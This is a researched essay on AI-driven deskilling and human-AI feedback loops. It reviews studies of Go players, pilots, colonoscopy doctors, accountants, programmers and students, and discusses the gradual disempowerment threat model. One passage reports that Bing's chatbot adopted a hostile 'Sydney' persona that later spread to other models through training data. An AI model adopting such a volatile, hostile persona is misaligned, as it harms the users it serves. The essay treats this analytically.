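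This argument also does not cover the abilities Ferdman worries about, since planning a life and judging well are not basic abilities in this sense. Kelly and Burkell say people have to learn critical thinking through instruction and practice, which would make it one of the abilities that Cash and colleagues expect to suffer. Someone could keep a good working memory and still lose the skill of using it to think a problem through.

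### Skills nobody need mourn

Appiah accepts that deskilling happens and asks which cases are bad. Many are harmless because the work has gone, as with Morse code after the telegraph lines closed. Other skills were drudgery, like long division on paper. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who uses language models to draft grant proposals and doesn't care if he gets worse at writing them, because he considers the writing a performance that funders demand and would rather spend the time on science.

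When a job requires less skill, it can also open to more people. The sociologist Richard Sennett studied a Boston bakery where, in the 1970s, Greek men judged the bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s, a mixed group of men and women ran the ovens from a screen. They were also cheaper to employ, and they knew they weren't really bakers. At one of the pulp mills that Shoshana Zuboff visited in the 1980s, operators who no longer handled the pulp spent more of their time anticipating problems, and one said that "just thinking" had become part of the job. Another operator compared working through the computer to riding a powerful horse while somebody else held the reins. Sennett and Zuboff chose these vivid cases to make a point, and the cases don't show how often people gain more than they lose.

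Evidence from professional players of the board game Go is closer to a measurement. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a world champion, and programs stronger than any human soon became available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used one such program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed comparatively little over the first 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from previously played sequences.

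The players might simply have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would help little. Players improved even on the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. They also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had diverged from earlier ones, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other causes remain possible, but the timing and the tests make a good case that the players learned something. They also had good reason to learn, because professionals still have to choose their own moves in competition, whereas an analyst can use an AI assistant when writing a report.

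### If the pair does better, why test the person alone?

For most work, people care about the result. Appiah notes that in pooled data from 24,000 patients, AI assistance raised the detection of growths in the bowel by roughly 20%. He argues that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse such help out of pride, even if using it made them slightly less sharp on their own. On this reasoning, it matters little how well the analyst performs without AI.

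Zhao (2026) proposes a test of this idea in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*. If the person and the AI together do at least as well as the person once did alone, ability has moved to the pair rather than being lost. If both the pair and the person alone do worse on new problems, the person has been deskilled. But a strong enough AI system would pass this test with a partner who contributed nothing, so one also has to compare the pair with the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that did so across 106 experiments. The pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23.

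One reason to care about unaided performance is that somebody has to check the AI's work, and some of the skill needed to check it probably comes from having done the work. An analyst who has never built a table from raw claims data will struggle to notice that a row is missing. Yet this reason weakens as AI improves. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, when the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's, and the results varied widely. But if the pattern holds, more human checkers will make results worse instead of better as AI improves, at least on tasks with a right answer.

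People would still have two jobs. One is deciding what they want, which Margondai and colleagues distinguish from verifying an answer and think is less likely to fade through offloading. The other is checking whether the AI really is better, without relying on the AI's own assessment, and rechecking as systems and tasks change. This second job requires some people with excellent unaided skills, but it doesn't obviously require every analyst to have them.

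People may also need their own skills when the AI is unavailable. Appiah's example is a pilot who has supervised an autopilot for thousands of hours and freezes when it fails. Appiah thinks it is often enough for such reserve skills to exist somewhere in the system. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared an enemy might jam satellite signals, and a few sailors who can use a sextant may be enough for a fleet. Another response is to protect people's access to the AI. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if an AI system has become part of the surroundings in which someone reasons, even if only as a support, an institution that disrupts it owes that person a justification in proportion to what it takes away.

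Better AI may weaken this reason by making breakdowns rarer, but people will also have handed over more by the time one comes, so each could do more harm. A right to a justification also doesn't help when the power fails or the user can't afford the AI. How many people need reserve skills depends on the kind of failure. A few navigators can guide a whole fleet, but a few good report writers can't cover for every insurance company whose assistant goes offline in the same fortnight. Regular drills, which Appiah recommends for offices as well as cockpits, would be an easy precaution, provided that the staff had the skill to begin with.

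The remaining reason to keep some abilities is that people value them for their own sake, and this reason holds however good AI becomes. If it is good to be able to make up one's own mind, it stays good when a machine could do it better, just as AlphaGo did not make it pointless to play Go well. Appiah, whose view here is close to Ferdman's, is most troubled by the loss of judgement, imagination and empathy, which he calls "constitutive" deskilling because those capacities make us human. People value far fewer abilities for their own sake than they need for checking AI's work or coping when it breaks down, and they will disagree about which ones.

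A defender of the adaptation view can reply that anyone who values an ability remains free to practise it. But Appiah's history of music suggests that people may not use that freedom. In middle-class homes of the nineteenth century, people who wanted to hear a symphony usually had to play it themselves, in an arrangement for four hands at one piano. The gramophone gave them whole orchestras and a far wider repertoire, and they began to leave their pianos unused, though they could still have played them.

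## The view that the danger lies in people and AI shaping each other

Ferdman and Appiah both weigh what people gain and lose by relying on AI. On the feedback view, these gains and losses matter less than the direction in which people and AI systems change each other, because nobody chooses that direction. Something similar has happened with older technologies. Cars made it practical to live in spread-out suburbs, where people need cars. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives this as an example of how two parts of a culture can evolve together until both are hard to change. This could happen without any driver, builder or car maker wanting a town where people can't shop on foot, because each only had to make a sensible choice in the circumstances the others had created.

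### One turn of the cycle

With AI, the cycle has four steps. First, the assistant changes what people do and what they approve of. The insurance analyst has a deadline, so she accepts a draft with five headings, and after a year of such drafts a report without headings looks untidy to her. Second, the company behind the assistant may record which drafts she keeps, to learn what its customers find useful. Third, engineers fit the next version to reactions like hers. They could follow their own taste instead, but customers might reasonably object. Fourth, institutions adapt to the result. Her employer rewrites its template to match the drafts because rival insurers now report faster, and new recruits learn from the template. The recruits' reactions then influence later versions of the assistant.

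Although nobody here is careless or greedy, trouble arises at the third step if the approval that engineers rely on partly results from a preference shift. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a repeated choice may reflect an independent preference, earlier exposure or both. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and plausible, and a reviewer who read any single reply would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the replies could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the risk, not as evidence that it happens.

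### Coevolution and machine culture

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. It focuses on recommenders, the algorithms that suggest videos, products or driving routes. Librarians and advertisers also influenced what people chose, but recommenders do so in more places, more persuasively and faster, across far more users and products. They also leave a record of each suggestion and response, which companies can use to train the next version.

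One of their examples is a simulation of police patrols by Ensign and colleagues. Each day, a program sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers report the crimes they discover, and the program uses those reports for its next prediction. Officers discover more crime where they spend more time, so the program keeps sending them back. In the long run, the simulated pattern of crime no longer resembles the historical one. Ensign and colleagues also found a correction that makes the program less likely to send officers back to a district as it takes in the crimes they discover there. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated traffic and found that navigation services can lengthen journeys and raise emissions once enough drivers use them, even though each driver is following sensible advice.

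These simulations show that such a loop can go wrong without bad intentions, but the researchers built the loops themselves. To study a real one, they would need records of what a platform recommended, how users responded and how the company retrained the system on those responses in each round. Pedreschi and colleagues say that no such data are available, and that outsiders don't even know how often platforms retrain. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that existing results often conflict because researchers use different data and methods.

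Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, describe the loop in evolutionary terms. Culture changes because people come up with new ideas and practices (variation), pass them on (transmission) and adopt some more than others (selection). AI systems now affect all three processes. Image generators produce new designs, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommenders influence which ideas people see. People also select among AI systems when they rate answers during training. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that people also do this when they favour one company's model over another's.

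Brinkmann and colleagues worry that selection by human approval could favour falsehoods that people find appealing. But they don't predict where the loop will lead. A few dominant models might make cultures more alike, or models tailored to each user might leave people without a shared picture of the world. They also think people and machines could benefit each other. The framework is useful for deciding what to measure, but it is hard to refute because it allows for all these outcomes.

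*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) compares the joint adaptation of people and AI to Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. People who rely on AI put more of their effort into monitoring and judging its output, and developers build these new habits into later systems through training, interfaces and objectives. Solé and colleagues do not think this has to end badly. In what they call a regulated pairing, the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the pair does. When that control weakens, the pairing becomes dysregulated, and errors and dependence grow instead of being corrected. Even intelligent people can lose control through isolation or attachment to an assistant that keeps encouraging them. Solé and colleagues do not measure how common either kind of pairing is.

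### Institutions that no longer need people

The most alarming version of the feedback view concerns the fourth step, in which institutions reorganise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour, thinking and cooperation, which gives those who run them a reason to keep everyone else educated and reasonably content. The paper argues that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

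A government, for instance, needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their people. The same reasoning applies to the economy. When they wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output went to pay for labour. If AI took over the labour, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, destructive ideologies used to be limited by their need for living believers, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies without any.

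All of this can happen without an AI system seizing power. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so people who lose influence in the economy can also lose it in politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to replace it. The insurance company might stop training analysts while they are still better than the assistant, which would make the assistant more likely to replace them.

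In that case the company would be causing the never-skilling that worries defenders of the erosion view. But the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on any loss of skill, since people could remain as capable as ever and still lose influence because no institution needed what they could do. That possibility is also a problem for the adaptation view, whose defenders tend to count a change as harmless if people are content with the result.

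The comparison with oil states is only suggestive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state can grow rich from a resource without abandoning its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Every existing state does too, so none can show what happens when that need disappears entirely. Their conclusion that the loss of influence would be global and permanent is therefore a forecast based on incentives, with little direct evidence to support it.

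One small cultural loop has already begun. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. People could then easily get models from other companies to behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but none of those companies had intended to copy Sydney.

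### Feedback that does not escalate

Media researchers studied a similar loop before chatbots existed. In the "reinforcing spirals" model, which the communication researcher Michael Slater proposed in 2007, people choose news and entertainment that suit their interests and views. What they read and watch then affects those interests and views, and so their next choice. Li and colleagues stress that other experiences can weaken this process and that it does not always escalate. Long (2023) reinterprets the model as an explanation of why people's attitudes often stay the same. For example, a conservative who reads a conservative newspaper every day may become harder to persuade without becoming more conservative.

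A feedback loop can reinforce itself and still settle down. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' taste by one unit, and each round of retraining adds half as much change as the round before. The total approaches two units but never exceeds it. If each round instead adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Defenders of the feedback view therefore need to show that the loop is strong, not just that it exists.

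Evidence from social media suggests that algorithms matter less than many people feared. Early research on "filter bubbles" treated algorithms as the decisive influence on what people see online, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues, later work gave more weight to users' own choices. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a study of YouTube in which recommendations could contribute to political polarisation, but mainly through users' existing preferences.

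Li and colleagues hypothesize that the feedback loop could be stronger with assistants than with social media feeds, though they do not claim to have shown this. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas an assistant can write a new answer to the user's latest objection and may remember earlier conversations.

### Is coevolution only an analogy?

In biology, coevolution usually means that two populations, such as flowers and the insects that pollinate them, each affect which members of the other survive and reproduce. AI systems do not reproduce. Solé and colleagues themselves note that people can copy, pause or reset an AI system without any loss to it, and that its objectives come from outside it. They expect Darwinian coevolution only if AI systems gain real agency and evolve on their own.

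Culture may not evolve by selection either. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) argues that Darwin's theory needs a distinction between inherited and acquired characteristics, which culture lacks. People change ideas on purpose as they think them through, and these changes outweigh the random variation that arises when one person learns from another. An engineer who rewrites a training objective likewise changes a system on purpose.

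Selection can still operate when people choose deliberately. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) points out that Darwin treated animal breeding as a special case of natural selection, and that intentionally producing an idea doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Breeding is also a good comparison for AI training because breeders can get results they did not want, such as the breathing problems in dogs bred for flat faces.

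The feedback view depends on only two causal claims, that AI systems change users and that changed users affect later systems. It can be true even if AI systems don't evolve in a strict sense. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports a proposal by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues to treat large models as a social technology, like markets, bureaucracies or the printing press. People and markets clearly shape each other, even though markets don't reproduce.

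The objection is stronger against the claim that nobody is in charge. A company chooses what to train its models to do, much as a breeder chooses which animals to mate, so it bears some responsibility for the result. But a company that chooses to give users whatever they approve of has left part of the decision to them, and if what they approve of is changing, the company hasn't chosen what its models will end up doing.

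### Who pushes back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Customers who dislike a product can switch to another. Because governments also respond differently, Jedlička expects countries to diverge instead of drifting towards the same loss of influence. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tight control over it.

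Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose power to one that does not, and that a remedy in one part of society can create dependence in another. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies and shared the money among citizens, they would depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

Jedlička's account is also less reassuring than it seems. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. In place of a smooth decline, he describes serious social conflict. His objection gives good reason to doubt that people will lose influence everywhere and without a struggle, but no reason to expect them to keep it.

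Resistance also depends on people noticing a change and disliking it. Jansson describes how Swedes drove on the left in cars with the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous, until the country switched sides in 1967. Anyone who tried to overtake could see the danger, and the Hollywood writers likewise knew what they stood to lose. A user whose taste has shifted towards an assistant's style has no complaint, because she judges the result by her new taste and likes it.

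People adopt only some of what AI systems produce, however. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated an unintuitive but superior strategy that an AI system had found, but later learners did not take it up. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) then showed that people can preserve such strategies if, among other conditions, they can learn them and recognise that they work better. These conditions are a useful filter when people can see whether a strategy succeeds or fails. But the analyst has no score for how well a report reads, so she has to rely on a sense of style that the assistant may already have changed.

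## Do experts lose skills they already have?

The insurance analyst has no score for her reports, but researchers have scored the work of airline pilots and of doctors who search the bowel for growths, both with and without a machine's help. Their results allow a first test of the erosion view's claims about deskilling.

### Why a skill can fade unnoticed

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) draws on older research showing that people who stop practising lose more skill at tasks that demand hard thinking than at mainly physical ones. People can also stop practising only part of a task. A radiologist whose AI system marks suspicious areas still reads scans every day, but she gets less practice at finding those areas herself. Because AI systems take over recognising and judging, the skills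 that fade fastest, Macnamara and colleagues expect them to cause more decay than earlier automation did.

The radiologist may not notice the change. She would expect to be rusty after five years away from radiology, but she has been working throughout, and her results have been good, perhaps better than before. Her daily work doesn't show how well she would do without AI, so her own opinion of her skill is weak evidence. Macnamara and colleagues proposed all this as a theory in 2024, when they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

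### Pilots

Research on pilots supports the claim that thinking skills fade first. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

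Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They had nearly 18,000 hours of experience on average, but only two at least sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. Even so, the group flew fairly well this way. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying, a difference that was not statistically significant.

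Casner and colleagues found that the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking tasks. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently, instead of the flight computer. They also had to spot faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. Performance also varied with how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying, which suggests that those who follow the automation closely may keep more of their skill.

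Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure a decline. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation for the pilots' trouble with navigation, since all 16 remembered thorough training in the older method. The US aviation regulator has responded to such evidence by recommending that pilots regularly fly by hand. But steering is the skill that fades least, so practising only that would miss the skills more likely to fade.

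### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. An AI system can analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

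*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. The system then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with examinations from "off" days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

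Before the system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. After the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

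This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could be the cause. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. But they may not have been busier overall, because the extra examinations filled time that screening had taken up.

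The patients changed between the two periods, which is more worrying. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas to find, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment allowed for both differences, though it divided ages only into under 60 and 60 or over. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients were being examined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that they had no withdrawal times, meaning how long a doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. If the doctors hurried more on days without AI, that could account for the result.

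The study's secondary outcomes did not clearly decline, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But these outcomes are weaker evidence against a loss than they seem. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the confidence interval only just included no change. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

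Two other results give better grounds for doubt. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working alone. But the same figures would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall in detection without AI was also very uneven. Among the five women doctors the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that chance could explain. There is no obvious reason why AI should harm women's skills more. Perhaps a few doctors had an unusually good autumn and then returned to their normal level. Budzyń and colleagues raise that possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates, and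 in a later reply to critics they called their study "hypothesis-generating".

### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths. Doctors who have learned to wait for the marks may keep waiting when the system is off.

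van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the Polish study, propose a more favourable explanation, close to the adaptation view. A doctor might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and to decide which growths matter. That would be a sensible division of labour with the AI on, and it becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when it is off. The Polish data can't show whether the doctors did redirect their effort in this way.

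A doctor may miss an adenoma through inattention or lost skill. The harm to the patient is the same, but the remedies differ. A reminder might be enough to make an inattentive doctor look carefully again, whereas one who has lost the skill would need practice. The speed of recovery should therefore help to tell the two causes apart. Macnamara and colleagues similarly distinguish between deferring to a machine's bad advice, which stops once the machine is gone, and losing a skill, which doesn't come back immediately.

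### Norway and Japan

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure includes growths other than adenomas and doesn't require a laboratory report.

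| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI's help. When they stopped using it, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. They had apparently neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it. This is weak evidence because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They were also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

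The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' performance, either while they used it or afterwards. Three of the six did worse in the last phase than in the first, and three did better.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo et al., 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared 4,712 patients, matched for characteristics such as age and sex. Doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of examinations with AI and 32.4% without it, according to a conference abstract on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo et al., 2025).

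The team looked for deskilling by keeping a running score of unassisted examinations to show whether results were drifting above or below an acceptable standard. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI was introduced got better at working without it, while the others stayed about the same. The team concluded that the AI had not deskilled anyone. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, so the better doctors might have improved as much or more without it. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included people who had developed the AI system.

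A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the two groups of patients may also have differed in some way that the matching did not account for. Either way, a steady detection rate does not prove that a doctor's skill is steady, because the doctor can maintain that rate by finding many tiny growths while getting worse at finding the dangerous ones.

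### Why the three studies may disagree

The Oslo researcher Yuichi Mori worked on all three studies, so the disagreement does not come from rival research groups. Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests may explain it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians did their final examinations on average about four months after their AI-assisted ones, which would be long enough for a lapse in attention to pass. But the Japanese doctors were also using AI throughout and showed no decline, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

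The doctors may also have differed in how much they relied on the AI. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. A doctor who ignores the marks on the screen keeps practising her own search, so removing them makes little difference to her performance. The Norwegian team also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

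Chance may explain much of the remaining difference between the studies. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegians, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The measures differ, but a true reduction of 15% or 20% in the odds would fit both results. The Norwegian result is also consistent with a fall in the polyp detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

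The later studies therefore do not refute the Polish one, though they make a large and lasting loss of skill within a few months look unlikely. A smaller loss, or a temporary lapse on days without AI, remains possible. None of the studies tested doctors who had used AI for nearly every examination over many years.

### An accounting firm without its software

A case from accounting shows what can happen after longer and more complete reliance, though on conventional automation rather than modern AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants had for years let a program handle the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. When the firm switched to a less automated program, the accountants could not do the work themselves. This caused major problems for clients, according to an interview with Rinta-Kahila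 in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who rely on a program become complacent. They lose track of what it does, stop keeping up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully. Their skill then fades, which makes them even more dependent. One of the accountants told the researchers that, with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the loss of skill, because the accountants had every reason to get the work done. Managers grow complacent too, so the loss can stay hidden until the program is gone.

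The researchers chose this firm because the damage had already come to light, so the case doesn't show how common such losses are. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, and any who joined afterward may never have learned the process. Still, the accountants had handed over the whole process, whereas the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI even after it arrived, and that much practice may be enough to preserve most of a skill.

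### Programmers

Some experienced programmers now leave most of their coding to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company for 28 months, until AI tools were writing most of their code. It examined where the extra work went, especially code review, but not what the developers could still do alone. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote much more code and also deleted much more. Their way of working clearly changed, but that could happen with or without a loss of skill.

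Surveys come closer to the question. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a problem, though the researchers caution that such answers don't establish a measurable change in ability. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked programmers to compare working with and without AI on 26 points. With AI, they reported spending less time reading documentation and stepping through code to find out what it was doing, both of which one would expect to keep a programmer sharp. They also reported becoming deeply absorbed in the work less often and losing track of what their code was supposed to do more often. Yet they reported practically no change in how much they solved hard problems independently, although that result only just passed the statistical test for "no change".

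Programmers may not be good judges of whether they have lost skills. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. But if experts can be wrong about how long a job took, we shouldn't put much weight on their impressions of what they could do unaided. None of these studies tested experienced programmers without AI after years of using it.

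### A study that could settle the question

A better study would randomly assign experienced doctors, not just their patients, to work with or without AI for several years. Researchers would test all the doctors without AI beforehand and every six months afterwards. The tests could use recorded examinations in which the researchers already know where the growths are, so that a change in patients could not affect the results. Because searching a recording is easier than handling a camera, the researchers should also track unassisted examinations of real patients, including withdrawal times.

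Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This design needs fewer doctors because each serves as their own comparison. But if a lost skill takes months to return, doctors who start with AI will still be affected when they work without it, and the trial will underestimate the harm. Separate groups of doctors, one with AI and one without, are safer for studying slow changes.

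To distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, the researchers could offer a reward for every growth found in some tests. If the AI group then caught up, its members had only been paying less attention. At the end of the study, the AI group would work without AI and take tests daily at first, then weekly. Doctors who were back to normal by the second day probably never lost the skill, while those who needed two months of practice probably did. A third group could use AI but have regular days without it, as van de Sande and colleagues propose, to show how much practice is enough to maintain the skill.

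If the AI group fell behind and recovered slowly, the erosion view would be right about deskilling in this skill, but one skill would not settle whether people's basic abilities decline. If the group kept pace for years, the adaptation view would have much stronger support than it has now. Doctors may object to withholding a system that could help patients, but this objection is weaker for experienced doctors like those in Norway, who found no more polyps with the system than without it. Finding a comparison group is a harder problem, because researchers need experts willing to work for years without AI, and in programming such people may already be hard to find.

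## Do learners fail to acquire skills in the first place?

The pilots and doctors learned their work before they had machines to help them, but the recruits at the insurance company start out with an AI assistant, so they risk never learning the skills at all, which is called never-skilling. Learners are easier to study than experts because researchers can teach people something new, let a random half use AI, and then test everyone without it.

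### Why practice scores mislead

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that seeing the finished product is no substitute. A trainee who writes a muddled report finds out which step she didn't understand and has to fix it. If an assistant drafts and revises the report for her, it may be just as good, but she has skipped the work that would have taught her something.

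Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is what someone can still do later. A student gets through more pages by rereading notes than by trying to recall them, but usually remembers more after trying to recall them. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call obstacles such as the effort of recall "desirable difficulties". An AI system that removes them could raise practice scores while reducing learning.

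*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty ordinary classrooms, over four ninety-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, students practised material they had already covered in class, then took an exam without any help. During practice, all students had their textbook and notes. One group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model with added instructions, written with teachers' input and meant to protect learning.

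Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, which used a textbook, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. (These are percentages of the control group's score, not percentage points.) Practice grades were therefore a poor guide to how much students had learned.

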